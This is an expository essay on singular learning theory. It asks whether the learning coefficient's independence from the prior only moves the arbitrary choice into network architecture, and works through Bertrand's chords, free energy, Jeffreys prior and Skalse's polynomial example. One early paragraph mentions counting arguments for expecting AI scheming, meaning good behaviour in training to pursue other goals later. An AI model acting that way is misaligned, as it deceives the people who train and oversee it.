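# Does the prior-invariance of the learning coefficient only move the arbitrary choice into the network architecture?

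## Priors, weights and functions: what the question is about

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over roughly the last two decades. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, a positive number defined for each solution a model can reach. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner gives more and more of its probability to those with the lowest λ as data accumulate.

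Such a learner has to start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible solutions before any data arrive, and critics of Bayesian reasoning have long complained that this starting point is arbitrary. λ seems to avoid the complaint, because it is the same for every prior that is smooth and nowhere zero or infinite. But λ also depends on how the network turns its parameters into behaviour, and somebody has to choose that too. Whether the arbitrary choice has only moved into the design of the network is partly a mathematical question and partly a philosophical one. It has some practical importance in AI safety, where people use claims about how "many" networks are of a certain kind to argue about what training will probably produce.

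### Weights and the functions they compute

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture is the design that determines how the weights combine to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights but not the architecture.

Different weights can give a network the same function. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input x by a and the result by b, so that its output is abx. It computes the function 6x with a = 2 and b = 3, but also with a = 6 and b = 1, or with a = −2 and b = −3. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that sends each setting of the weights to the resulting function the parameter-function map. Here the map sends the pair (a, b) to the straight line through the origin with slope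 ab. All such lines form the network's function class, the set of functions it can express with some choice of weights.

The map from weights to functions is many-to-one, and the set of weights that gives a function has a different shape for different functions. The line with slope 6 comes from every pair with ab = 6, and these pairs form a hyperbola. The zero function, which has slope 0, comes from every pair with a = 0 or b = 0, and these pairs form two axes that cross. The crossing point is a simple example of the singularities that give singular learning theory its name.

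A network with a single weight w and output wx has the same function class, since it can also express every line through the origin. Its parameter-function map is different because each line comes from exactly one weight. The two architectures are two parametrisations of one function class, meaning they label the same lines by weights in different ways.

The difference starts to matter once there is a prior. Suppose we draw every weight at random, uniformly between −1 and 1. This prior on weights induces a prior on functions through the parameter-function map. The probability of a set of functions is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce them. In the one-weight network the induced prior is flat, so a tenth of the draws give a slope within 0.1 of zero and another tenth give a slope steeper than 0.9 in either direction. In the two-weight network about 33% of the draws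 land within 0.1 of zero and only about 0.5% are steeper than 0.9, because multiplying two numbers between −1 and 1 usually gives a number closer to zero than either. The two-weight map therefore turns a flat prior on weights into an unintended preference for shallow lines.

Philosophers and machine learning researchers call such a preference an "inductive bias". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that Wilson and Izmailov formulate a prior over the parameters of a deep network and use the term for how this prior distributes probability over the functions.

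In larger networks the unevenness is enormous. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output of 0 or 1. The 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function turned up. A curve with no free parameters fitted the counts, and they extrapolated it to estimate that the probabilities of the most and least probable functions differ by 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were the ones with short descriptions. Drawing the weights from a Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution, or changing the variance, hardly altered the overall curve. This last finding concerns one architecture, but it suggests that the prior on weights matters less than one might fear and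 that the map from weights to functions matters a great deal.

### Counting arguments and Bertrand's chords

People often use counting arguments to predict what kind of network will result from training. In the simplest counting argument, a process picks one item from a large collection that holds far more Xs than Ys, and there is no particular reason to expect a Y, so the process will probably pick an X. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed an argument of this form for expecting scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued against such arguments in an essay.

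The argument from "more Xs" to "probably an X" relies on the principle of indifference. John Maynard Keynes named the principle and formulated it as saying that if one knows of no reason to expect one alternative rather than another, then relative to that knowledge they have equal probability (quoted in Drory 2015, *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*). This seems harmless for the six faces of a die, but much less so when the alternatives are functions, goals, or points in a continuous space, because then one has to decide what to count.

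Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, show that counting functions can give the wrong answer. They used the same 128 inputs and trained networks on the correct outputs for 64 of them. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit the training data but differ on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picks uniformly among these functions does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Trained networks with a strong preference for simple functions did far better when the target function was simple. Treating all functions as equally likely therefore wrongly implies that such networks cannot generalise. Treating all weight settings as equally likely gives a different prediction, because each function's probability is then the share of weight space that produces it.

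The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic illustration of this trouble in the late 1880s. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. One can choose a random chord in several ways.

One way to draw a random chord is to pick two random points on the circumference and join them. If one turns the triangle so that a corner sits on the first point, the chord is longer than a side exactly when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. A second way is to pick a random radius and a random point on it, and take the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Such a chord is long enough whenever the point is nearer to the centre than to the circumference, so the probability is 1/2. A third way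 is to pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is longer than a side when the point falls inside a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each calculation is correct, but the first treats endpoints as equally likely, the second distances along a radius, and the third midpoints. The phrase "a random chord" doesn't determine a probability until someone chooses a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region of possibilities receives. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) includes a proof that every number from 0 to 1 is an admissible answer if the principle of indifference requires only that turning the circle should make no difference.

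In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes used symmetry to argue for a unique answer to Bertrand's problem. Since the problem mentions neither the size nor the position of the circle, he proposed that the answer should not change when one shrinks or shifts the circle, and he derived 1/2. Drory objects that the implications of these symmetries depend on the physical procedure for selecting chords. Jaynes imagined someone throwing straws at the circle from far away. If someone instead throws a dart and draws the chord centred on the point where it lands, the same symmetries lead to 1/4. On this view Jaynes's invariance is real but holds only after one has chosen a procedure, and Bertrand's problem was about that choice.

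These problems do not arise for a die, because its probabilities do not come from ignorance. The philosopher of science Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that the physical set-up fixes the probabilities for coins and dice, because people make the die a good cube and roll it with vigour. Anyone who knows how a device makes its selections does not need the principle of indifference.

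### Free energy

The learning coefficient enters through a quantity called the free energy. Suppose that a model with weights w gives the observation Xᵢ the probability p(Xᵢ | w), and that φ(w) is the prior density on the weights. Averaging over the prior gives the probability of all n observations together before anyone has settled on particular weights. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this average:

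F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁ | w) · p(X₂ | w) · … · p(X_n | w) φ(w) dw

A low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. Free energy can also be computed for a small region around one solution by restricting the integral to that region. If one region has a lower free energy than another, it receives more of the posterior (the learner's distribution over weights given the data), by a factor of e raised to the difference between their free energies.

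Watanabe worked out how the free energy grows with the number of observations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives his theorem in this form:

F_n = nL_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here L_n is the average loss per observation, −log p(Xᵢ | w), at the best weights. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number that comes with λ, and O(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The theorem needs some technical conditions, chiefly that the error is an analytic function of the weights (one that a power series describes near every point). It applies to Bayesian learning, not to ordinary training by gradient descent.

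The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only as log n, so the more accurate solution eventually has the lower free energy. With fewer observations, a simpler solution can have the lower free energy despite a slightly higher loss. For example, if one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 per observation and a λ higher by 5, the two free energies are equal at about 54,500 observations, ignoring the smaller terms. Below that number, the worse-fitting solution has the lower free energy. When two solutions fit equally well, the first terms cancel and the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy.

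### The same number as a volume

A different definition of λ makes its meaning easier to see. Let K(w) be the error of the weights w, measured by how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution (technically, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two). For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of fixed size, K is just the average squared gap between the network's function and the true one, up to a constant factor. Now ask how much prior probability belongs to weights whose error is below some small tolerance t. As t shrinks towards zero, this mass behaves like a constant times

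t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

So λ is the exponent that governs how fast the set of nearly perfect weights shrinks as the allowed error is reduced, and a small λ means it shrinks slowly. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret λ, when m = 1, as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) does the calculation near a single setting of the weights instead of over all of them, which is why the coefficient is called local.

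A rough argument shows why the two definitions agree. After n observations, the log-probability of the data under a weight with error K is about nK lower than under the truth. This gap is negligible when K is well below 1/n, but when K is far above 1/n the weight contributes almost nothing to the average that defines the free energy. That average is therefore close to the best achievable probability times the prior mass of the weights with error below 1/n. Substituting t = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives the terms λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

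In the one-weight network with output wx, if the true function is zero, the error is w² up to a constant factor. It is below t when w lies between −√t and √t, which has probability √t under a flat prior on the interval from −1 to 1. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1. This is the regular case, in which different weights always give different predictions and the error rises quadratically in every direction. With d weights, the low-error region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with radii of order √t, so its volume scales as t^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Each weight adds a penalty of half of log n, the same as for an extra parameter in classical statistics.

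Suppose next that the network uses the same weight twice, so that its output is w · w · x. The error is now w⁴. It is below t when w lies between −t^(1/4) and t^(1/4), which has probability t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. There is still one weight and one perfect setting of it, but the error is much flatter around that setting. For t equal to one in ten thousand, a hundredth of the prior meets the tolerance in the regular network and a tenth of it in this one. Liam Carroll's introduction to the subject, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, treats 2λ as an effective dimension (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the algebraic geometers' name for λ). By this measure, the network w · w · x has an effective dimension of one half at zero, although it has one weight.

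When a regular and a degenerate solution fit equally well, a learner increasingly favours the degenerate one as the data grow. For example, a model with one weight w and error (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has two perfect solutions, a regular one at w = −1 with λ = 1/2 and a degenerate one at w = 1 with λ = 1/4. Ignoring sampling noise, a learner with a flat prior favours w = 1 by about 29 to 1 after ten thousand observations and by about 290 to 1 after a hundred million. The odds grow as n^(1/4), where n is the number of observations and the exponent is the difference between the two coefficients.

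### What the prior cannot change, and what the architecture can

If this learner's prior instead had ten times more density around w = −1 than around w = 1, the odds would drop to about 2.9 to 1 and 29 to 1. The prior's effect remains a factor of ten, while the odds from the geometry grow without limit. In the free energy, this factor is part of the bounded remainder. Lau and colleagues note that a prior that is positive at the solution contributes nothing to the leading terms, and they omit the prior from their definition. Carroll adds that the choice of prior remains a philosophical matter with finitely many data and becomes irrelevant only in the limit.

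This seems to avoid Bertrand's problem. Two people with different priors on the weights will compute the same λ for the same solution, as long as neither prior rules out any weights. A counting argument based on λ could therefore be made without defending a particular prior.

The choice of architecture would need a defense, though. The three architectures below express the same lines through the origin. Each has a flat prior on weights between −1 and 1, and the true function is zero in each case. Errors are given up to a constant factor.

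| Output of the network | Prior share of slopes within 0.1 of zero | Error | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wx | 10% | w² | 1/2 | 1 |
| abx | 33% | a²b² | 1/2 | 2 |
| w³x | 46% | w⁶ | 1/6 | 1 |

Levine works through the error a²b². The region of small error lies close to the two crossing axes, the exponent stays at 1/2 instead of rising to the regular value of 1, and an extra logarithm appears. The cubed weight changes the exponent itself. For any line with a nonzero slope, all three architectures give λ = 1/2 and m = 1. So the zero function has no advantage over other lines in the plain network, a logarithmic advantage in the two-weight network, and an advantage of a power of n in the network with the cubed weight. Changing the prior on a network's weights does not alter that network's row in the last two columns, as long as the prior is positive.

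A cubed weight is an odd thing to build, but the same phenomenon occurs in deep linear networks, which pass an input through several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear in between. Furman and Lau observe that multiplying the weight matrices together gives a single layer with the same input-output behaviour, but that the geometry of the deep network's weight space is highly non-trivial.

The learning coefficient λ does not depend on the prior, but it does depend on the parameter-function map. This map can be seen as an arbitrary choice, like the unstated method of drawing a random chord in Bertrand's paradox, which determines the answer but isn't justified by anything in the problem. It can also be seen as a physical fact about the device that selects the outcome, like the shape of a die, which an engineer settled before anyone asked about probabilities.

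## Which changes of prior and coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged

Both sides of the argument accept that λ is the same for all positive priors and keeps its value under a large family of changes of coordinates. The proofs are short and rely on an important condition, which is that the prior must be neither zero nor infinite at the solution.

### Why positive priors agree

In the earlier example of lines through the origin, f(x) = cx, the true slope is zero and the error is c², ignoring a constant factor. Suppose the prior density on c stays between 0.1 and 5 near zero. For small t, the slopes with error below t fill the interval from −√t to √t, which has length 2√t, so their prior mass is between 0.2√t and 10√t. Both bounds are proportional to √t, so the prior mass must also shrink like √t as t goes to zero. λ is the exponent of t in this rate, so λ = 1/2. The same reasoning gives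 1/2 for any other prior density that is bounded above and below by positive constants near zero.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) proves the general case. If the prior density φ is smooth and positive at a solution w₀, then near w₀ it lies between two positive constants, α₁ and α₂. The prior mass of the low-error weights near w₀ is therefore between α₁ and α₂ times their volume. Constant factors affect neither the exponent λ nor the multiplicity m, so both are the same as for a flat prior. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) states that replacing the error with another function that stays within constant factors of it also changes neither number, so one can write the error as c² and ignore the noise level and the spread of the inputs.

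Aoyagi's own proof uses an integral instead of a volume. Raise the error to the power −s, multiply by the prior density, and integrate over the weights near the solution. The integral is finite for small s, and λ is the value of s at which it becomes infinite. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, work through the easiest case, in which a learner estimates the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1. The true mean is 0 and the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The error is θ²/2, and for s below 1/2 the integral comes to

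2^s / (1 − 2s)

which blows up at s = 1/2. Replacing the uniform density by one that stays between α₁ and α₂ multiplies the integral by at least 2α₁ and at most 2α₂. This can't turn a finite integral into an infinite one, so λ stays at 1/2.

The argument fails if no such constants exist. Suppose the prior density on the slope c behaves like |c|^a near zero. It is infinite at zero if a is negative and vanishes there if a is positive. The prior mass of the slopes between −√t and √t is then proportional to t^((a+1)/2), so

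λ = (a + 1)/2.

Any a above −1 gives a valid probability distribution, so anyone allowed to use these priors can give the zero function any positive λ.

Statisticians use such priors. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012) covers a mixture of two binomial distributions where one would be enough. This is like modeling each batch of coin tosses as coming from one of two differently biased coins when there is only one coin. The prior on the share of batches from the unneeded coin is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density near a share of zero behaves like the share to the power η − 1. For η up to 1/2, λ equals (1 + η)/2 and so depends on the prior, while for all larger η it is 3/4.

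When η is below this threshold, the prior is so concentrated near zero that the learner drops the spare coin. When η is above it, the learner keeps both coins and gives them the same bias. The share then lies inside its range, where the Dirichlet density is positive, so η no longer affects the coefficient. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) reports the same kind of switch for mixtures with L possible outcomes, at a hyperparameter of (L − 1)/2.

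### Smooth changes of coordinates

Coordinates are labels for functions, so we can change them without changing the functions. Suppose we label the line with slope c by a number v instead, where c = v + v³. What should happen to the prior?

One possibility is to carry the prior over, so that every set of slopes keeps its probability. The density in v is then the density in c multiplied by the Jacobian, here 1 + 3v², the rate at which c changes with v. This leaves λ unchanged because the low-error slopes have the same prior mass in either coordinate. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling.

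The person could instead ignore the old prior and put a new positive prior directly on v. The corresponding density on slopes is the new density divided by 1 + 3v². For v between −1 and 1, this divisor lies between 1 and 4, so the density on slopes is still positive, and by the earlier argument λ is still 1/2.

Lau and colleagues prove the same for any number of weights. They require the map between the two sets of weights to be a local diffeomorphism, meaning that the map and its inverse are smooth near the solution. The Jacobian determinant then lies between two positive constants, which take the place of α₁ and α₂. They point out that the result depends on taking the limit of small errors. The volume of the low-error weights changes with the coordinates at every fixed tolerance.

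This gives λ an advantage over older measures of how "flat" a solution is, many of which use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Rectified linear units pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply all the weights into one such unit by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten, the network computes the same function and λ stays the same, but some of the second derivatives change a hundredfold.

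The new weights need not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows that λ stays the same when we add weights that do nothing, or replace one weight by a sum u₁ + u₂. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their sum has density 1/2 at zero, so the induced prior on the old weight is still positive there. Padding a network with idle or duplicated weights therefore doesn't make any solution look simpler. The result requires that small changes in the new weights can move the old weights in every direction at a nonzero rate.

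### A relabelling that changes the coefficient

We can now write c = u³. Every real number has exactly one real cube root, so u labels each line through the origin once, just as c does. The map from u to c is smooth and invertible, but its derivative, 3u², is zero at u = 0. Its inverse, the cube root, therefore has infinite slope at zero, so the map is not a diffeomorphism there.

This is the network with the cubed weight again. When the true slope is zero, its error u⁶ is below t for u between −t^(1/6) and t^(1/6), so λ is 1/6 for a positive prior on u, compared with 1/2 for a positive prior on c. *Singular learning theory*, a set of introductory exercises, similarly cubes the mean of a normal distribution and has the reader check that the ordinary and cubed versions can express exactly the same distributions.

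This doesn't contradict the theorem about priors. Take u uniform between −1 and 1 and translate its density into slopes:

½ · |du/dc| = (1/6) · |c|^(−2/3)

This prior on slopes is not positive in the required sense, because its density is infinite at c = 0. The density has the form |c|^a with a = −2/3, so the formula (a + 1)/2 gives 1/6, as it should. Translating in the other direction also breaks the positivity condition. A uniform prior on c becomes the density 3u²/2 on u, which vanishes at u = 0. The prior mass of the region where u⁶ is below t is √t, so λ is again 1/2 when calculated in u.

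So someone with a flat prior on c and someone with a flat prior on u get different values of λ, though each prior is smooth and positive in its own coordinate and neither person has made a mistake. Whether a prior is smooth and positive depends on the choice of coordinates, so a prior over functions alone can't be classified as positive or not in the sense the theorem needs. The theorem establishes that two priors give the same λ if they are positive in the same coordinates, or in coordinates connected by a diffeomorphism. Real architectures contain many places where a weight or a product of weights has a vanishing effect, which is how two designs can express the same functions and still differ in λ.

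### Jeffreys prior

If the trouble is that a flat prior means different things in different coordinates, an obvious remedy is a prior that comes out the same in all of them. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one in the 1940s. It uses the Fisher information matrix I(w), which measures how fast the model's predicted probabilities change as the weights change, and sets the prior density proportional to

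√det I(w)

Relabeling the weights multiplies the determinant of the Fisher information by the square of the Jacobian, so its square root is multiplied by the Jacobian itself. A density must change by this same factor for every set of functions to keep its probability. Jeffreys' rule therefore gives the same prior in different coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) describes this prior as the uniform distribution when volume is measured by the Fisher information instead of by the weights. Regions of equal volume then contain equally many functions that can be distinguished using data.

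For lines through the origin with normal noise of variance 1, the Fisher information for the slope c is the average of x², which does not depend on c. Jeffreys prior on c is therefore flat, and λ = 1/2. For u, where c = u³, the Fisher information is the average of x² multiplied by (3u²)², so the prior density is proportional to u². On the interval from −1 to 1 this density is 3u²/2, which is the flat prior on c written in terms of u. It therefore gives λ = 1/2 again, and the cubed weight no longer gives the zero function an advantage.

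The same thing happens in neural networks. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (Watanabe, 2000) compares positive priors with Jeffreys prior for models that have d weights and can represent the truth exactly. With a positive prior, λ is at most d/2, because the error near a perfect solution grows at most like the squared distance, so the low-error volume shrinks no faster than in the regular case. At degenerate solutions it shrinks more slowly. With Jeffreys prior, either λ = d/2 and m = 1, or λ is larger than d/2. The determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero at the degenerate solutions, so the prior is smallest where the extra volume lies, and this cancels or outweighs the effect of that volume.

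Watanabe also treated networks with a single hidden layer. For a positive prior, he gave an upper bound on λ that depends on how many hidden units the true function needs. For Jeffreys prior, he showed that λ = d/2 and m = 1 even when the true function needs fewer hidden units than the network has. In a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, each hidden unit has ten input weights, a threshold and an output weight, so d = 240 and λ = 120 under Jeffreys prior.

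| Hidden units the true function needs | λ with a positive prior | λ with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the zero function) | at most 10 | 120 |
| 5 | at most 37.5 | 120 |
| 20 | at most 120 | 120 |

The positive prior greatly favours functions that a smaller network could compute, but Jeffreys prior does not favour them, at least in the terms that grow with n.

Degenerate solutions lose their advantage under Jeffreys prior, which depends only on how well data can distinguish the functions from one another (and, strictly, on how many times the network repeats each of them). The advantage therefore comes from treating the architecture's own weights as the natural coordinates, the ones in which a sensible prior should be smooth and positive. A prior stated directly on functions can restore the advantage. For example, the density (1/6)|c|^(−2/3) on slopes does so without reference to u,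 but it makes the preference for shallow lines explicit, and someone then has to defend that preference.

Jeffreys' rule defines no prior for the two-weight network with output abx. Doubling a and halving b never changes the function, so the determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero at every setting of the weights. Networks of rectified linear units have the same rescaling symmetry and the same problem. In such cases one has to measure volume among the functions themselves. For the lines, this gives the flat prior on slopes again, but it is hardly practical for a large network.

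Watanabe recommended positive priors for prediction, because the learning coefficient λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. After n observations, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the learner's prediction for the next observation is about λ/n. For the function that needs five of the twenty hidden units, this is at most 0.00375 after 10,000 observations with a positive prior, compared with 0.012 with Jeffreys prior.

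In his view, Jeffreys prior suits a different task, finding out how large the true model is. If the truth again needs five units, the coefficients with Jeffreys prior are 30 for a five-unit network and 120 for a twenty-unit one, which penalizes the oversized network heavily. With a positive prior the coefficients differ by at most 7.5, so the oversized network is much harder to rule out.

Watanabe gives a good reason for using positive priors, which is that the learner will predict better if a smaller network could compute the truth. This reason doesn't depend on indifference between possibilities. If the truth needs all twenty units, neither prior has an advantage in λ. But Watanabe also bounds the free energy when no setting of the weights gives the truth exactly. With a positive prior and a moderate amount of data, the learner can do about as well as if it used whichever smaller network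 had the best tradeoff between accuracy and λ log n. So the truth need only be close to something simple, meaning something that needs few units of this architecture. Whether the world is like that is an empirical question, and the invariance of λ has no bearing on it.

### What the invariance leaves out

All of this concerns the limit of infinite data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives a formula for the posterior odds of two regions of weight space. It has separate terms only for the regions' differences in loss and in the learning coefficient λ, and groups all smaller contributions, including the prior's, into a remainder.

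 When two regions A and B fit equally well and have the same multiplicity, the odds of A against B are about

C · n^(−Δλ)

where Δλ is the coefficient of A minus that of B. The constant C contains the ratio of the prior densities in the two regions, along with factors for the detailed shape of the error around each solution.

Suppose Δλ = 1/2 and n is a million. The factor n^(−Δλ) then favours B by 1,000 to 1. A prior that is 1,000 times denser around A cancels this, and both priors are positive. If the prior favours A by a factor of R, B overtakes A after about R^(1/Δλ) observations, ignoring the shape factors. For R = 1,000, that means a million observations if Δλ = 1/2, a trillion if Δλ = 1/4, and about four if Δλ = 5.

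The prior can matter even in large networks, where differences in λ can be large, because the prior ratio also grows with the size of the network. If the prior treats the weights independently and is twice as dense around A in each of 1,000 weights, the ratio is 2^1000, or about 10^301. With a million observations, a Δλ of about 50 offsets this ratio.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, discuss a proposal to compare models by a penalty of λ log n, which would spare the user from specifying a prior. They object that the prior can be highly influential in singular models and that the difficulty disappears only asymptotically. They would rather compute the full probability of the data, including the prior. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, are much more sympathetic to the theory. They use λ to compare computer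 programs that give the same outputs, but they still expect the smaller terms of the free energy to play a significant role and call the emphasis on λ only a starting point.

With finite data, a relabelling that preserves λ can behave like one that changes it. In the network with the cubed weight, λ is 1/6 only if the true slope is exactly zero. At a true slope of 0.001 it is 1/2, the same as in the plain network. But 10,000 observations determine the slope only to within about 0.01, and about 21.5% of the cubed network's prior lies on slopes that close to the truth, whether the truth is 0 or 0.001, compared with 1% of the plain network's. The exercises in *Singular learning theory* include plotting this effect, with the free energy at low n looking the same for a truth near the singularity as for a truth on it.

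A change of coordinates can also preserve λ while greatly changing C. Let c = u³ + 0.001u, which adds a small linear term to the cube. The derivative at zero is now 0.001 instead of 0, so this is a diffeomorphism, and λ = 1/2 for every positive prior on u. But slopes too small to distinguish from zero with a million observations have a prior mass of about 9.7% under a flat prior on u and 0.1% under a flat prior on c. The two learners' values of C differ by a factor of up to 1,000. The ratio of their prior masses grows toward that limit with more data, but takes well over a hundred million observations to come close.

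## The objection that the arbitrary choice has only moved

Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on inputs outside their training data. He reasoned that understanding how a learner generalises requires knowing its inductive bias, which for a Bayesian learner comes from the prior on the weights together with the parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for every positive prior and a very wide range of maps, so on their own they can't be used to predict which functions a particular learner will favour. In particular, a low λ need not correspond to a simple function, because one can build learners in which it corresponds to a complicated one.

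A reader of the post asked why this should count against the theory. If networks learn functions with low λ instead of functions with short descriptions, perhaps the theory is the better account of them. Skalse answered that describing a function as having a low λ is a type error (a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object), because the same function can have a high λ in one learning machine and a low λ in another.

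Skalse's answer was about generalisation, but it also bears on whether λ escapes Bertrand's problem. If a function has a λ only relative to an architecture, then whoever picks the architecture picks the λ. This freedom is about as large as the freedom to pick a prior. Suppose a prior on the slope c of a line has a continuous, positive density between −1 and 1, and let u be the prior probability of a slope below c. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the prior was, and each line has exactly one u. So anyone who wants a particular prior of this kind can build a network with the single weight u, put a flat prior on it, and truthfully report that λ is the same for every positive prior on u. The theory restricts this a little by requiring the map from u to c to be analytic. With one weight, such a map can give a line a λ below 1/2 but not above it.

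Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by the criticism. In a comment that another reader posted for him, he pointed out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions. The theory therefore does take the map into account, and Skalse's own example relies on this. Forré is right that nobody can calculate λ without a map, although Skalse is also right that the general theorems hold for all the maps alike. But Forré's correction strengthens the objection about arbitrariness, because it puts the map among the things that someone has to supply.

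Forré also cited Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected error is about λ/n after n observations, which he finds a very satisfying statement about generalisation. Skalse had called such guarantees a sleight of hand, arguing that they ensure good results only relative to the learner's implicit prior. This seems slightly unfair, since the result holds for each true function separately and not just on average over the prior. But the error is small only for true functions with small λ, and the map determines which functions those are.

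### A polynomial with fifteen weights

Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials of degree up to four. It has fifteen weights, and its output is

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, and each lower coefficient has one more factor than the one above it. (Skalse first used the opposite order, and reversed it when a commenter noticed that it favoured the constant function.) Suppose the training data consist of one point, f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit, and most people would guess 1. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights that compute it can move in more directions without changing the function. He concludes that this model is biased towards complicated functions and will generalise worse than a simple model without surplus weights. He adds that the same construction works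 with 500,000 weights and 50,000 data points.

The learning coefficients don't quite support his claim. Suppose first that the data cover at least five different inputs, so that they determine the polynomial. Up to constant factors, the error is then the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. This sum is small only if all five errors are small, and no weight appears in two coefficients, so the prior mass of the low-error region is roughly a product of five masses. The exponents therefore add. A coefficient whose true value is zero contributes 1/2 to λ however many factors it has, just as in the network with output abx, and k factors add k − 1 to the multiplicity. A nonzero coefficient also contributes 1/2 to λ but adds nothing to the multiplicity. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, the same as in ordinary regression with five coefficients.

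*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) covers networks that multiply L distinct weights, where λ is 1/2 however large L is. The error along the direction in which all the weights shrink together suggests a lower value, 1/(2L), because the product behaves like w^L there. But randomly drawn weights are hardly ever all small at once, and the product is already small when one of them is.

Only the multiplicity m distinguishes the polynomials. It is 11 when x⁴ is the truth and 7 when 1 is, so the free energy is lower for x⁴ by 4 log log n. Skalse claimed a difference in this direction, but the effect is weak. Going from a million observations to a trillion increases the advantage in marginal likelihood by a factor of 16, whereas a difference of 1/2 in λ would increase it by a factor of 1,000. With enough data, the model also generalises no worse than ordinary regression, because the expected error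 is about 2.5/n in both.

The example needs repeated weights to make its point. Suppose the output is instead

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³x³ + θ₃⁵x² + θ₄⁷x + θ₅⁹

The powers are odd so that each coefficient can have either sign. There are now five weights, and each polynomial comes from exactly one setting of them. A coefficient that is the kth power of a weight contributes 1/(2k) to λ if its true value is zero and 1/2 otherwise. This gives x⁴ a λ of about 0.89 and the constant function a λ of about 1.34. If we reverse the order of the powers, so that x⁴ gets the ninth power and the constant term the first, the two values swap.

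| True function | λ with fifteen distinct weights | m with fifteen distinct weights | λ with repeated weights | λ with the powers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1.34 | 0.89 |

The last two columns are for models with the same five-dimensional function class and the same number of weights, but they rank the functions in opposite orders. One model needs about a third fewer observations to reach a given expected error when the truth is x⁴ than when it is 1, while the other needs about a third fewer when the truth is 1.

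Skalse's data set has only one point, however, and λ doesn't separate the candidates when all the data are at a single input. The error is then the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the five coefficients. In his fifteen-weight model, this sum always changes at a constant rate with θ₁, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every setting of the weights that fits the data.

In this case, the choice between the candidates depends on the prior. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, their average square is 1/3, and a product of k of them has an average square of (1/3)^k, so the longer products tend to be small. The best linear estimate of the five coefficients, given that they add up to 1, then assigns 67% of the total to x⁴ and 0.8% to the constant term. If the weights are instead uniform between −3 and 3, their average square is 3, and the estimate assigns 67% to the constant term and 0.8%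 to x⁴. Both priors are positive around the solutions. So the example supports Skalse's view that inductive bias depends on the prior and the map together, but it doesn't work in the way he described.

### Networks that disagree about the zero function

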